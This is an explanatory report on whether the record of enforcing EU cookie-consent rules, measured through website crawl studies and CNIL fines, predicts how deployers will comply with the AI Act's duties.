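# Does the enforcement of EU cookie-consent rules predict how deployers will follow the AI Act?

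## What do the cookie rules and the AI Act require, and of whom?

Under European Union law, a website needs a visitor's consent before it places most kinds of cookie on the visitor's device. A cookie is a small file that lets a site, or an advertising company working through the site, recognise the same browser later. Member states have had to include this requirement in national law since May 2011, but many websites still do not meet it. The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, or AI Act) entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies to companies that develop AI systems and to organisations that use them in their work, which the Act calls deployers. Both laws cover a very large number of organisations, most of them small, and rely mainly on national authorities for enforcement.

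"Predict" can mean several things. In the most ambitious sense, it means that the compliance gap, the share of those bound by a rule who do not follow it, will be about as wide among deployers as among websites. That is a lot to expect when the two laws have different requirements and compliance costs.

On a more modest reading, the cookie rules predict only the pattern of compliance, meaning which duties, firms and countries lag behind. If websites readily put up banners but went on tracking people who clicked "refuse", they would have reached formal compliance, where the required notice or button exists, without effective compliance, where the conduct behind it also meets the rule. One could then expect deployers to do the same, even if the rates of compliance differ. The pattern may also depend on who can see a breach. An outsider can detect the breach of a visible duty without access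 to the organisation, while the breach of an internal duty shows only in the organisation's records or working practice.

The cookie record might also predict how compliance changes over time, for instance whether it rises after the first fines and how many years that takes. The cookie rule has been in national law for about fifteen years, while the oldest deployer duties under the AI Act have applied for less than two, so the AI Act's first years should be compared with the cookie rule's first years rather than its present state.

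### The cookie rule

The consent requirement is in Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive (Directive 2002/58/EC), a law on privacy in electronic communications. The article originally gave users the right to be informed and to refuse, but a 2009 amendment replaced the right to refuse with a consent requirement. Anyone who wants to store information on a user's device, or read information already there, must now first give the user clear and comprehensive information, including about the purposes of the storage or access, and obtain consent.

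Storage or access needs no consent if its sole purpose is to transmit a communication over a network, or if it is strictly necessary for an online service that the user has expressly requested. A cookie that remembers the contents of a shopping basket therefore needs no consent, but one that tracks a reader across sites for advertising does. The rule covers more than cookies and has no exemption for small businesses. In practice it applies to website operators and to the advertising and analytics firms whose cookies load with the page.

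The directive relies on general data protection law for the meaning of consent. Since 25 May 2018, that law has been the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. The organisation relying on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

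The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the ePrivacy Directive and the GDPR together in its Planet49 judgment of 1 October 2019. Planet49, a German company, had run an online lottery in 2013 whose entry form included a pre-ticked box agreeing to cookies from a web analytics service. A German consumer federation sued, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the case to the Court. The Court held that a pre-ticked box does not produce valid consent, because nobody can tell whether a user who leaves it ticked has read or even noticed it. This applies whether or not the cookies hold personal data, since Article 5(3) of the ePrivacy Directive protects the device itself against intrusion. The Court added that the site must tell users how long the cookies last and whether third parties can access them.

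The common phrase "GDPR cookie enforcement" thus covers two laws. A site that sets an advertising cookie before the visitor clicks anything breaks the national law that implements the ePrivacy Directive. If the site or its partners then build a profile of that visitor without a legal basis, they break the GDPR. Because a directive works through national law, each member state has its own version of the cookie rule, sets its own penalties and chooses the body that enforces the rule. In France and many other countries that body is the data protection authority, which also enforces the GDPR; in some others it is the communications regulator. Many of the well-known "GDPR" cookie fines were imposed under national ePrivacy law.

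Two EU reform packages have nearly the same name. The Digital Omnibus on data is a proposal to amend the GDPR and the cookie rule, and the EU institutions are still negotiating it. The Digital Omnibus on AI is already law, as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It amended the AI Act but not the GDPR or the ePrivacy Directive, so a deployer whose AI system handles personal data must follow the AI Act as well as the older rules. Secondary accounts give different adoption dates for this regulation, probably because several steps could count as adoption. The Official Journal dates Parliament's position to 16 June 2026, the Council's decision to 29 June and the signature to 8 July. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

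### Providers and deployers

Unlike the cookie rule, the AI Act divides its duties by role. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the current definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it, gives it away or starts using it under its own name or brand. A deployer is a person or body "using an AI system under its authority", unless the use is personal and non-professional. If a retailer buys software to rank job applicants, the software company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer.

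The Act covers deployers established in the EU, and those outside it if people in the EU use their systems' output. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, someone who makes a deepfake at home and posts it on social media falls outside the Act, but someone who regularly earns money that way is a deployer. When an employee uses a system on an employer's instructions, the employer is the deployer, not the employee. The employer remains the deployer when it brings in freelancers to operate the system.

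A deployer can also become a provider, sometimes without noticing. Under Article 25 of the Act, this happens if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants may therefore take on a provider's much heavier duties. The original provider must then help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one.

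### The deployer duties and their dates

The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, but some chapters began to apply earlier. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI for banned practices (Article 5) | Every deployer | 2 February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the two bans added by the Omnibus |
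| Support for the AI literacy of staff (Article 4) | Every deployer | 2 February 2025; amended wording from 27 July 2026 |
| Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation (Article 50(3)) | Deployers of such systems | 2 August 2026 |
| Labels on deepfakes and on some published text (Article 50(4)) | Deployers that generate or manipulate such content | 2 August 2026 |
| Proper use of high-risk systems (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III; 2 August 2028 for regulated products under Annex I |
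| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | Mostly public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers | 2 December 2027 |

Article 5 bans the use of certain AI systems as well as their sale, so it applies to deployers. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, summarises the original list in *Prohibited practices* as manipulative, exploitative and social control or surveillance practices. The list includes social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and most police use of live facial recognition in public places. An ordinary company is probably most likely to encounter the ban on inferring employees' emotions, which has medical and safety exceptions.

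The first of the two bans added in 2026 covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people who have not consented, and the second covers child sexual abuse material. A deployer breaks them only if it uses a system in order to generate or manipulate such material. Accidental output does not put the deployer in breach, and neither does lawful use of a system whose provider neglected the safeguards. The first ban also uses the GDPR's description of consent and adds that consent must be explicit.

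The AI literacy duty has the widest reach, applying to a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot as well as to a bank. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy* quotes the legal definition, which covers the skills, knowledge and understanding needed for an informed deployment of AI, along with awareness of its opportunities, risks and possible harm. Until July 2026 Article 4 required providers and deployers, in the words of the European Commission, "to ensure a sufficient level" of literacy among their staff and others who handle AI systems on their behalf. The amended article requires them to "take measures to support the development" of that literacy, and expressly states that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. The recitals, which give the legislators' reasons, mention the burden on smaller enterprises. Compliance will be harder to count after this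 change, because an employer can now meet the duty through modest efforts whose results nobody has to measure, and it is hard to say what would count as a breach short of doing nothing.

### Notices, labels and the chatbot question

Article 50 contains the transparency duties, which resemble the cookie banner more than anything else in the Act. Two of its paragraphs bind deployers.

Under Article 50(3) of the AI Act, a deployer must inform people when it exposes them to a system that uses biometric data to infer their emotions or intentions or to sort them into categories. The duty covers both live systems and later analysis of recordings. The deployer only has to tell people that the system is operating and does not have to explain why it uses it.

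Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deepfakes, meaning image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, a disclosure that does not spoil enjoyment of the work is enough. The label must appear no later than the viewer's first exposure to the content and be perceptible without special tools. Deployers therefore cannot rely on the machine-readable mark that providers must embed in AI output under Article 50(2). The European Commission does not require deployers to go back and label content generated before 2 August 2026, but encourages them to.

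The same paragraph covers AI-generated or manipulated text, but only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The duty does not apply if somebody holds editorial responsibility for publication and either a person has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it. In the Commission's view, a spell-check does not count as review, and the reviewer must examine the substance and have relevant knowledge. Readers can see whether an article is labelled, but they cannot check whether the exemption applies, because an unlabelled article looks the same whether or not anyone reviewed it.

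The Act's best-known transparency rule formally binds providers, not deployers. Article 50(1), as it appears in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. A shop that adds a bought-in chatbot to its website is a deployer, so if the chatbot fails to identify itself, the supplier is at fault under Article 50(1). If the shop had the chatbot developed and put it into service under its own name, the shop is itself the provider. A survey that counts unannounced chatbots on company websites would therefore mix breaches by providers with breaches by deployers, and nobody could separate them without knowing who built each system.

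### High-risk systems

The Act's longest list of deployer duties concerns high-risk systems. These include AI systems with a use listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. They also include AI systems that are part of certain regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices. A system in an Annex III area can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm under conditions the Act lays down. The provider makes that assessment and must document it before the system goes on sale.

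The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the duties in full. In plain words, a deployer of a high-risk system must:

- use the system according to the provider's instructions;
- put people in charge of oversight who have the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- make sure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them;
- monitor the system, suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may present a risk, and report serious incidents immediately;
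- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise;
- tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before it uses the system in the workplace;
- tell people that they are subject to the system, if it makes or assists decisions about them in an Annex III area;
- cooperate with the authorities.

Some rules apply only to certain deployers. Public authorities must check that a system is registered in the EU database and may not use it if it isn't. Police forces that use facial recognition to search recorded footage for a suspect need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, and must report on this use every year. Banks and other regulated financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in existing financial law.

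Nearly all of this happens inside the company. A rejected applicant who has other reasons to suspect that software was involved in the decision might notice that nobody told her about it. She cannot see whether the person overseeing the software had the authority to overrule it, or whether the logs still exist.

Article 27 also requires a much smaller group of deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty applies to bodies governed by public law and private entities that provide public services, for all Annex III systems except those in critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance (points 5(b) and 5(c) of the annex). For example, a city council that screens job applicants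 with AI will have to carry out the assessment, but a private manufacturer using the same software for the same purpose will not.

The assessment must describe how, for how long and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups of people it is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also explain how humans will oversee the system and what will happen if harm occurs, including how people can complain. The deployer then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks compliance with the AI Act, and submits a completed questionnaire based on a template from the European Commission's AI Office. Many of these deployers will already have written a data protection impact assessment under the GDPR. Since the Omnibus, they may refer to the relevant sections of that assessment or copy them in. This saves work but also makes it easier to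 produce a document that looks complete without thinking afresh about the system.

Article 111 of the amended AI Act also limits how many deployers Articles 26 and 27 will reach. If a system was on the market before the relevant start date, the high-risk rules apply to its operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly after that date. What counts is when the first unit of that type and model reached the market. If a software company first sold a recruitment tool in 2025 and does not change its design, a private employer can apparently keep using it after 2 December 2027 without any Article 26 duties, though the Article 5 bans and the GDPR still apply. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030. Anyone measuring the compliance gap in hiring in 2028 will first have to establish how old each employer's software is and whether its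 maker has redesigned it.

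## How large is the gap between the cookie rules and what websites do?

Anyone with a browser can test whether a website follows the cookie rule, whereas the evidence of whether deployers follow Article 26 will mostly be in their own files. A program can open a website, look for a banner, click "reject" and list the cookies that arrive afterwards. Researchers have run these crawls on samples of anything from a hundred sites to several million. Their estimates of the share of sites that ignore a refusal range from 5% to 86%, mostly because they counted different things. The broadest test, on about 16,000 European sites with a "reject" button, estimated the share at 65%. More than half of the banners in that study had no "reject" button.

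### The spread of the "reject" button

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues' *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) reconstructs what banners looked like at 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024. The pages came from the HTTP Archive, which loads millions of pages every month and stores the traffic, and the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine supplied files that the HTTP Archive lacked. A browser opened each stored page offline, and a program looked for a cookie banner and sorted its buttons by type.

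Dimova and colleagues sampled 11,364 sites in the 30 countries of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), with at most 500 per country. They drew the sites at random from those that Chrome users visit, and kept only sites that had a national address, such as .fr or .pl, and had archived copies for the whole period.

The program found a banner on 4,060 of the sites in September 2024. On 2,479 of them it found one at every date, which allows a fair comparison over time. Of those 2,479 sites, 73 (2.94%) offered both an "accept" and a "reject" option in September 2018, and 760 (30.66%) did in September 2024.

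The rise was uneven. Until March 2019 the number of banners with only an "accept" button grew, probably because sites were replacing notices that had offered no choice. Most sites therefore first responded to the GDPR's stricter wording on consent with a banner that people could only agree to. These banners then slowly gave way to ones with options to accept and reject, fastest during 2022 and again from December 2023. Dimova and colleagues link this pattern partly to regulators' decisions.

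The trend over time is more reliable than the figures for any single year. The archives often lacked the parts of a page that load its banner, and when the researchers checked 500 sites by hand, they found that their program had captured only 53.2% of the banners. By matching the stored traffic against the addresses of known banner suppliers, they also estimated that the program missed 41.49% of banners in 2018 and 49.59% in 2024. All 2,479 sites in the comparison already had a banner in 2018, so the figures leave out sites that added one later.

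The HTTP Archive visits pages from the United States, where some European sites show a different banner or none. In a test on 500 sites, 73.72% of the banners were detected from an EU address and 64.96% from a US address, a difference that Dimova and colleagues consider small. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect, based on screenshots of about 2,500 sites taken from both Paris and New York in December 2024. Among the European sites, 13.9% showed the Paris visitor a more compliant banner than the New York visitor.

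A bigger limit is that Dimova and colleagues judged compliance by one criterion, whether a banner offered a way to refuse. A "reject" option on a second screen was enough. They did not measure whether tracking stopped when somebody used it, so their figures cover only formal compliance.

Co-author Vincent Toubiana works for the CNIL, France's data protection authority. The CNIL's interests had little room to affect the trend, because a program counted the buttons. His job is a bigger concern for the paper's judgment of how much regulators achieved.

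Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues (2025) found more "reject" buttons in a live crawl from the late summer of 2024. For *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners*, they visited up to 10,000 of the most popular national sites in each of 31 countries (the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom) and collected data from 254,148 sites. Of these sites, 67% had a banner. On the first screen, 88% of the banners had an "accept" option and 45% had a "reject" option, while 9% had no options. The researchers checked the results against 3,100 screenshots and found that their program had recognised banners and their main buttons almost without error.

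Only 15% of the banners met the study's minimum standard, which required "accept" and "reject" options of equal visual prominence, and either a settings button or separate choices for each purpose with nothing ticked in advance. This is stricter than requiring only a "reject" button, but all of it follows from the principle that refusing should be as easy as accepting. It too covers only what the banner looks like.

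Grossman and colleagues had people rather than a program classify the banners in their screenshots, and judged 45% of the relevant sites fully compliant. They then ran an image model that estimates which parts of a picture draw the eye. On 38% of the compliant banners, the design steered attention towards "accept". That left about 28% of the sites with a banner that was both compliant and neutral in design.

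### What happens after a refusal

Measuring effective compliance requires pressing a button on the cookie banner. Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance*, built a crawler that does this on almost any site, whichever company made the banner. They started with 97,090 sites that were popular in 15 countries in March 2023 and visited them from German internet addresses. The crawler searched each page for a banner and translated its text into English where necessary. A language model then labelled the buttons, and the crawler opened any settings pages behind them.

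The crawler tested each site in up to five separate runs, depending on the buttons available. In each run it accepted cookies, refused them, closed the banner, saved the default settings, or did nothing. It then visited a few more pages of the site and collected the cookies. Another model used features such as name and expiry date to identify analytics and advertising cookies, which normally need consent. A site counted as tracking only if it set at least two such cookies, so that one misclassified cookie could not produce a violation.

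The crawl succeeded on 85,443 sites, and 72.2% of these had at least one potential violation. The main results were:

- Of the 64,828 sites that set analytics or advertising cookies, 32.0% had no banner. The share falls to 25.0% after a correction for banners that the program overlooked.
- Of the 33,431 sites whose banner had an "accept" button, 56.7% had no "reject" button.
- Of the 16,231 sites with a "reject" button, 65.4% set analytics or advertising cookies after the crawler had clicked it.
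- Of the 48,843 sites with a banner, 73.4% set such cookies before the crawler had made any choice.

Only 16.2% of the sites that tracked users after a refusal claimed a "legitimate interest", a ground for handling personal data under the GDPR that does not need consent. A task force of European data protection authorities has concluded that this ground cannot replace the consent that the ePrivacy Directive requires.

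Bouhoula and colleagues call these violations "potential" because a program cannot determine whether a site broke the law. Nouwens and colleagues note that some countries exempt cookies that only measure how well a service works, so some of the analytics cookies may have been lawful without consent. When the researchers checked 500 sites by hand, they found that the program had correctly identified 49 of the 78 sites that ignored a refusal and wrongly flagged five others. Because it missed more violations than it falsely reported, the true share could well be higher than 65.4%.

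Tang, Bui and Shin (2025), in *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe*, got a much higher figure with a stricter test. In October 2024 they crawled English-language sites among the world's 20,000 most popular, using IP addresses in eight places, including Ireland. They kept sites whose banners came from OneTrust or Cookiebot, two large consent management platforms, which supply cookie banners to websites. These platforms publish a list of each site's cookies by category, so the researchers could check each cookie against their choice for its category. They refused every category they could, reloaded the page, browsed on, and recorded which cookies the browser sent.

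On visits from Ireland, 86.09% of the sites kept using at least one cookie that the researchers had refused, and 90.19% used at least one that the banner did not list. Only 3.82% handled every cookie correctly. The study counted a single mishandled cookie as a violation and combined ten rounds of crawling, so a site that mishandled one cookie in one round counts the same as a site that ignored every refusal.

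In a newer crawl, from January 2025, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck loaded popular sites from ten countries and watched each for 60 seconds without touching the cookie banner (*Global Web, Local Privacy?*, 2026). Among popular sites with a German address, 44.6% contacted at least one advertising, analytics or social media tracker. These contacts do not prove that a tracker kept any data or even set a cookie. Leaving the banner alone is also a less demanding test than refusing, because a site that waits for a click may still track people who click "reject".

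The same crawl suggests that the rules have some effect despite the wide compliance gap. Yu and colleagues compared 420 globally popular sites across all ten countries. The sites contacted an average of 4.2 trackers when visited from Germany and 11.7 when visited from California, where the law lets sites track people until they object. Of the 72 sites that showed a banner in exactly two of the ten countries, 68 showed it in Germany and Spain, the only two EU members in the study. The comparison cannot prove that the law caused the difference in trackers, since advertisers may also value users in some countries more than in others. But the operators of those 68 sites evidently knew where European rules applied and changed at least the look of their pages there.

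### Why the figures differ

| Study | Date | Sites | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimova and colleagues | September 2024 | 2,479 sites with a banner since 2018, 30 countries | 30.66% offer "accept" and "reject" |
| Nouwens and colleagues | August–September 2024 | 169,901 sites with a banner, 31 countries | 45% have "reject" on the first screen; 15% meet the minimum standard |
| Grossman and colleagues | December 2024 | Sample of 2,579 EU and non-EU sites | 45% of relevant sites have a fully compliant banner |
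| Bouhoula and colleagues | Site list of March 2023 | 16,231 sites with a "reject" button | 65.4% track after a refusal |
| Tang and colleagues | October 2024 | Popular English-language sites with banners from two suppliers, seen from Ireland | 86.09% keep at least one refused cookie |
| Yu and colleagues | January 2025 | Popular sites with a German address | 44.6% contact a tracker before any choice |

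Estimates of the gap depend most on how compliance is tested. The estimate that 5% of sites ignore a refusal comes from *Do Cookie Banners Respect My Choice?* (2020) by Matte, Bielova and Santos. They studied sites that follow an advertising industry standard for recording consent, and checked whether the record stored in the browser matched the user's choice. Bouhoula and colleagues tested sites using the same standard but examined the cookies themselves, and found that 81.9% of 2,548 sites with a "reject" button kept tracking users who refused. A banner can therefore record a refusal correctly while the site continues to track the user, so checking only the records would have made nearly all of these sites appear compliant.

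The results also depend on which sites a study samples. Sites that buy a banner from a well-known supplier behave differently from those that build their own, and many early studies covered only the former because their banners are easier for a program to read. Bouhoula and colleagues found that 55.2% of sites with a Cookiebot banner ignored a refusal, ten percentage points fewer than in their whole sample. An influential earlier study they describe, *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), examined 680 popular British sites with banners from five suppliers and judged only 11.8% compliant. Midas Nouwens led both that study and the 31-country crawl of 2024, which found 15% compliant. These two figures are hard to compare because the studies covered different countries and kinds of site and defined compliance differently. Dimova and colleagues, who followed the same sites over roughly the same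 years, found a large improvement.

The gap between Dimova and colleagues' 30.66% and Nouwens and colleagues' 45% for "reject" options in September 2024 probably has a similar explanation. Dimova and colleagues followed sites that had put up a banner by 2018, and some of those sites may never have replaced it. Their archives also missed many banners from outside suppliers, and the two largest suppliers' banners include a "reject" option more often than banners that sites build themselves. The gap would probably be larger if Nouwens and colleagues had also counted "reject" options on later screens.

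How well a program recognises buttons can change the result severalfold. In *Accept All* (2021), Kampanos and Shahandashti searched about 17,000 British and Greek sites for certain keywords and found an option to refuse on only 6%. Bouhoula and colleagues later calculated that this kind of keyword search detects only about a third of the "reject" buttons that their own models find. Missing these buttons makes websites look less compliant than they are, though a program that overlooks whole banners or cookies can have the opposite effect.

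Compliance also varies widely between countries, although the rule is supposed to be the same across the EU. In the crawl by Nouwens and colleagues, 72% of Danish banners had a "reject" option on the first screen, compared with 20% in Bulgaria and Slovenia. The share that met the full minimum standard ranged from 28% in Spain to 3% in Slovenia. An EU-wide average therefore depends on which countries a study includes and how many sites it takes from each.

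These studies all miss one kind of tracking because crawlers, unlike real people, normally start with an empty browser. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) describes how it happens. Someone accepts the banner on one site, and a tracker sets a cookie. She then refuses cookies on a second site that uses the same tracker, but her browser may still send the tracker the cookie from the first site. A crawler that clears its cookies before every visit cannot detect this.

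### From formal to effective compliance

The results of Bouhoula and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how far effective compliance falls below formal compliance. Of the sites whose banner had an "accept" button, 43.3% also had a "reject" button (100% minus the 56.7% that lacked one). Of the sites with a "reject" button, 34.6% set no tracking cookies after a refusal (100% minus 65.4%). Multiplying the two gives the share of sites that both offer a refusal and honour it:

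0.433 × 0.346 ≈ 0.15

Out of 100 sites with an "accept" button, about 43 let visitors refuse cookies and about 15 act on the refusal. Counting every site that offers a way to refuse as compliant would overstate compliance almost threefold.

Multiplying the two shares does not require assuming that sites with a "reject" button honour refusals as often as other sites, because Bouhoula and colleagues measured the second share only among sites with that button. A small mismatch remains because the first share implies 14,482 sites with both buttons, whereas the second comes from 16,231 sites with a "reject" button. If all of the 1,749 extra sites honoured refusals, the result would fall to 11.6%, and if none did, it would rise to 16.8%.

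Dimova and colleagues found "reject" options on 30.66% of the 2,479 sites they studied in 2024. If those options were honoured as often as on the sites that Bouhoula and colleagues tested, effective compliance was about 10.6%, meaning that share of the 2,479 sites both offered a "reject" option and honoured refusals. On the same assumption, it was about 1% in 2018. Nobody has tested how often the 2,479 sites honoured refusals in either year, so the rise from 1% to 10.6% is only an illustration. If the operators who first added "reject" buttons were unusually careful and later ones merely wanted to avoid a fine, effective compliance rose more slowly.

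A stricter standard lowers the result. If one cookie is enough for a violation, as in the study by Tang and colleagues, only about 14% of sites honour a refusal. Multiplying that by 43.3% gives 6%, again assuming that the two samples behave alike. Even the 15% may be too high, since a site that stops tracking after a refusal may have set cookies before the visitor answered.

Bouhoula and colleagues also added about 20,000 less visited sites to break down their results by popularity. The last column of this table is the product of the other two.

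| Popularity rank of the site in its country | Has a "reject" button | Honours a refusal, if it has the button | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1,000 | 45.4% | 29.9% | 13.6% |
| Up to 10,000 | 42.4% | 35.8% | 15.2% |
| Up to 100,000 | 36.2% | 43.9% | 15.9% |
| Up to 500,000 | 36.2% | 42.8% | 15.5% |

The most popular sites were the most likely to have a cookie banner and a "reject" button, but the least likely to obey a rejection. Among sites that set tracking cookies, 24.4% of the top 1,000 had no banner, compared with 55.8% in the least popular group. Yet the most popular sites were slightly less likely than the rest to have a reject button that worked, so judging sites by their banners would have ranked the biggest ones too high. Larger operators probably have more to lose from a visible breach and more to earn from advertising, though the crawl cannot show their motives.

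## What did regulators do about cookies, and did it work?

France's CNIL has imposed the largest cookie fines, on very large companies. It has fined Google three times, for a total of €575 million, and has also fined Facebook, Amazon, Shein and the French retailer Fnac. Google, Shein and Fnac each changed the page or app at issue, in some cases long before the decision. It is harder to tell whether the fines also changed other websites. The steepest reported improvement was in the United Kingdom, where the regulator tested the 1,000 most visited sites and mostly just wrote to the operators of those that failed.

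### Why the CNIL can fine companies based abroad

Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, a company that operates in several EU countries answers mainly to one lead authority, in the country of its main European establishment. For many large technology companies, that country is Ireland. The one-stop shop does not apply to cookies, which fall under national law, such as Article 82 of the Data Protection Act in France.

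The CNIL's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* (2025), which announces its latest Google fine, explains that the CNIL may act on cookies a company places on devices in France if it does so as part of the activities of an establishment there. Google's French subsidiary therefore gave the CNIL jurisdiction over both the American parent and the Irish company.

Each authority deals only with its own territory, however. The CNIL counted only users living in France when it set that fine, so a company that tracks people in 27 countries may be fined in one and face no action in the other 26. The company may still apply the remedy more widely. After the French decisions of December 2021, Google changed its banner across the EU, as Dimova and colleagues note.

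### From guidance to fines

The CNIL published guidelines and a recommendation on cookies on 1 October 2020, gave websites until 31 March 2021 to adapt, and then started checking them. The CNIL's evaluation of its own campaign, *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023), reports 125 online checks and 94 orders to comply, issued in three waves during 2021. The CNIL closed the cases once the sites had corrected their practices.

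The CNIL opened sanction proceedings without such a warning against large companies that could not plead ignorance of the rules. Between 2020 and 2022 it imposed eight cookie sanctions totalling €421 million, including €35 million on Amazon. It fined Google €100 million in December 2020 and later announced another fine against the company, according to DW's *France fines Google, Facebook over cookies* (2022).

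The CNIL issued that second fine on 31 December 2021, together with Facebook's. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2022), it issued both because google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com did not let users reject cookies as easily as accept them. Google's €150 million fine consisted of €90 million for Google LLC and €60 million for Google Ireland.

| Decision | Company | Fine | Order to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
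| December 2020 | Google | €100 million | Three months |
| 31 December 2021 | Google | €150 million | Three months, then €100,000 a day |
| 31 December 2021 | Facebook | €60 million | Three months, then €100,000 a day |
| 1 September 2025 | Google | €325 million | Six months, then €100,000 a day for each of two companies |
| 1 September 2025 | Shein | €150 million | None, because the site had already changed |
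| 22 October 2026 | Fnac | €7 million | One month to prove compliance, then €10,000 a day |

Among these companies, only Google has received repeated cookie fines, and the CNIL found a different fault each time. The 2025 decision concerned Google's account-creation screens, which until October 2023 made it harder to refuse personalised advertising cookies than to accept them. Google then added an equally easy refusal button, but the CNIL still found a breach because the screens did not tell users that they could not have an account without some kind of advertising cookie. The breach affected more than 74 million accounts. The €325 million fine also covers advertisements that Google placed among Gmail users' emails without their consent, so the fine for cookies alone was smaller. The CNIL's sanctions committee called Google negligent, citing the fines of 2020 and 2021.

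Google's record suggests that a fine can make a company fix the screen it concerns without making the company careful about its other screens. It also shows the dispute moving away from missing buttons. The CNIL's *Cookie regulation* (2025), an overview of the two decisions of September 2025, reports that compliance is improving but that "cookie walls", which make access to a service conditional on accepting cookies, are becoming more common. Cookie walls are lawful in France if the choice is balanced and the user understands it. Those conditions are much harder for a program to check than whether a button exists.

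The online clothing retailer Shein had a "Reject all" button on its cookie banner. But when the CNIL inspected shein.com in August 2023, the site placed advertising cookies as soon as visitors arrived, and it kept placing new ones and reading old ones after they refused. Crawlers keep finding this kind of mismatch between what a banner offers and what the site does. The CNIL's *Cookies placed without consent* (2025) reports that Shein changed the site during the proceedings. Shein planned to appeal, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fined $379 Million by French Regulator for Cookie Consent Violations* (2025), which cites Reuters.

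### Three years to fine Fnac

The Fnac case began in September 2023 with a complaint by noyb, a privacy group in Vienna that brings cases against companies across Europe. According to noyb, Fnac's shopping app shared users' data with third parties as soon as it opened, and users had no way to agree or object.

*CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent* (Rijo, 2026) takes the later dates from the text of the decision. The CNIL ordered an inspection on 6 December 2023 and carried it out online on 6 March 2024, by downloading and opening the app as a customer would. By then the app displayed a consent banner, apparently added since the complaint, which warned that some cookies, including those used for recommendations, would run even if the user tapped "Continue without accepting". The inspectors tapped it and saw that the app still sent an identifier and the products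 they had viewed to an outside domain.

The fine followed on 22 October 2026, 37 months after the complaint and more than 31 months after the inspection. Fnac had stopped using the recommendation tool in late 2024, nearly two years before the fine, according to *La CNIL se penche sur FNAC/Darty* (2026), a report by PURR, a French campaign group that attended the hearing on 1 October. Fnac told the committee at the hearing that it had introduced consent after the CNIL's checks. On that account, the inspection changed Fnac's conduct before the CNIL fined it.

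According to PURR's report, Fnac argued that people who install a shop's app expect the shop's recommendations, and that arranging products on a screen is like arranging shelves. The rapporteur, the official who presents the case, answered that a retailer needs no personal data to suggest a charger to somebody looking at a phone, but does need it to base suggestions on a customer's past purchases. Fnac also called the rules on trackers unsettled. According to the CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*, the committee considered the case law on trackers for personalisation and commercial targeting consistent and well established.

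The rapporteur had proposed €10 million and no order, since the breach had ended. The committee lowered the sum to €7 million but ordered Fnac to prove that its new tool obtains consent where necessary. The committee may have had reason to doubt that the problem was over. PURR, an opponent of Fnac and so not a neutral source, states that the CNIL had sent Fnac a formal notice over unlawful cookies earlier in 2026, after PURR complained.

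Other cases took about as long. noyb complained about Google in August 2022, and the CNIL issued its decision three years later. Shein's fine came about two years after the inspection. In October 2026, Norway's authority fined the advertising company Xandr €8.5 million over data from the dating app Grindr, six years after noyb's complaint.

### Small fines and orders

Most websites are very different from Google, and the CNIL has procedures for them that take fewer resources. One is the order to comply, which it used again in December 2024 against publishers with misleading banners after many complaints from the public, according to the CNIL's *Cookies and tracking devices*.

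The CNIL has also had a simplified sanction procedure since 2022 for cases without legal difficulty. The chair or another member of the sanctions committee decides alone. The fine cannot exceed €20,000, and the CNIL cannot name the company. Between June and October 2026, the CNIL imposed 38 sanctions under this procedure, 23 of which began with complaints. Only some of the 38 concerned cookies; others covered data security, direct marketing and failure to cooperate.

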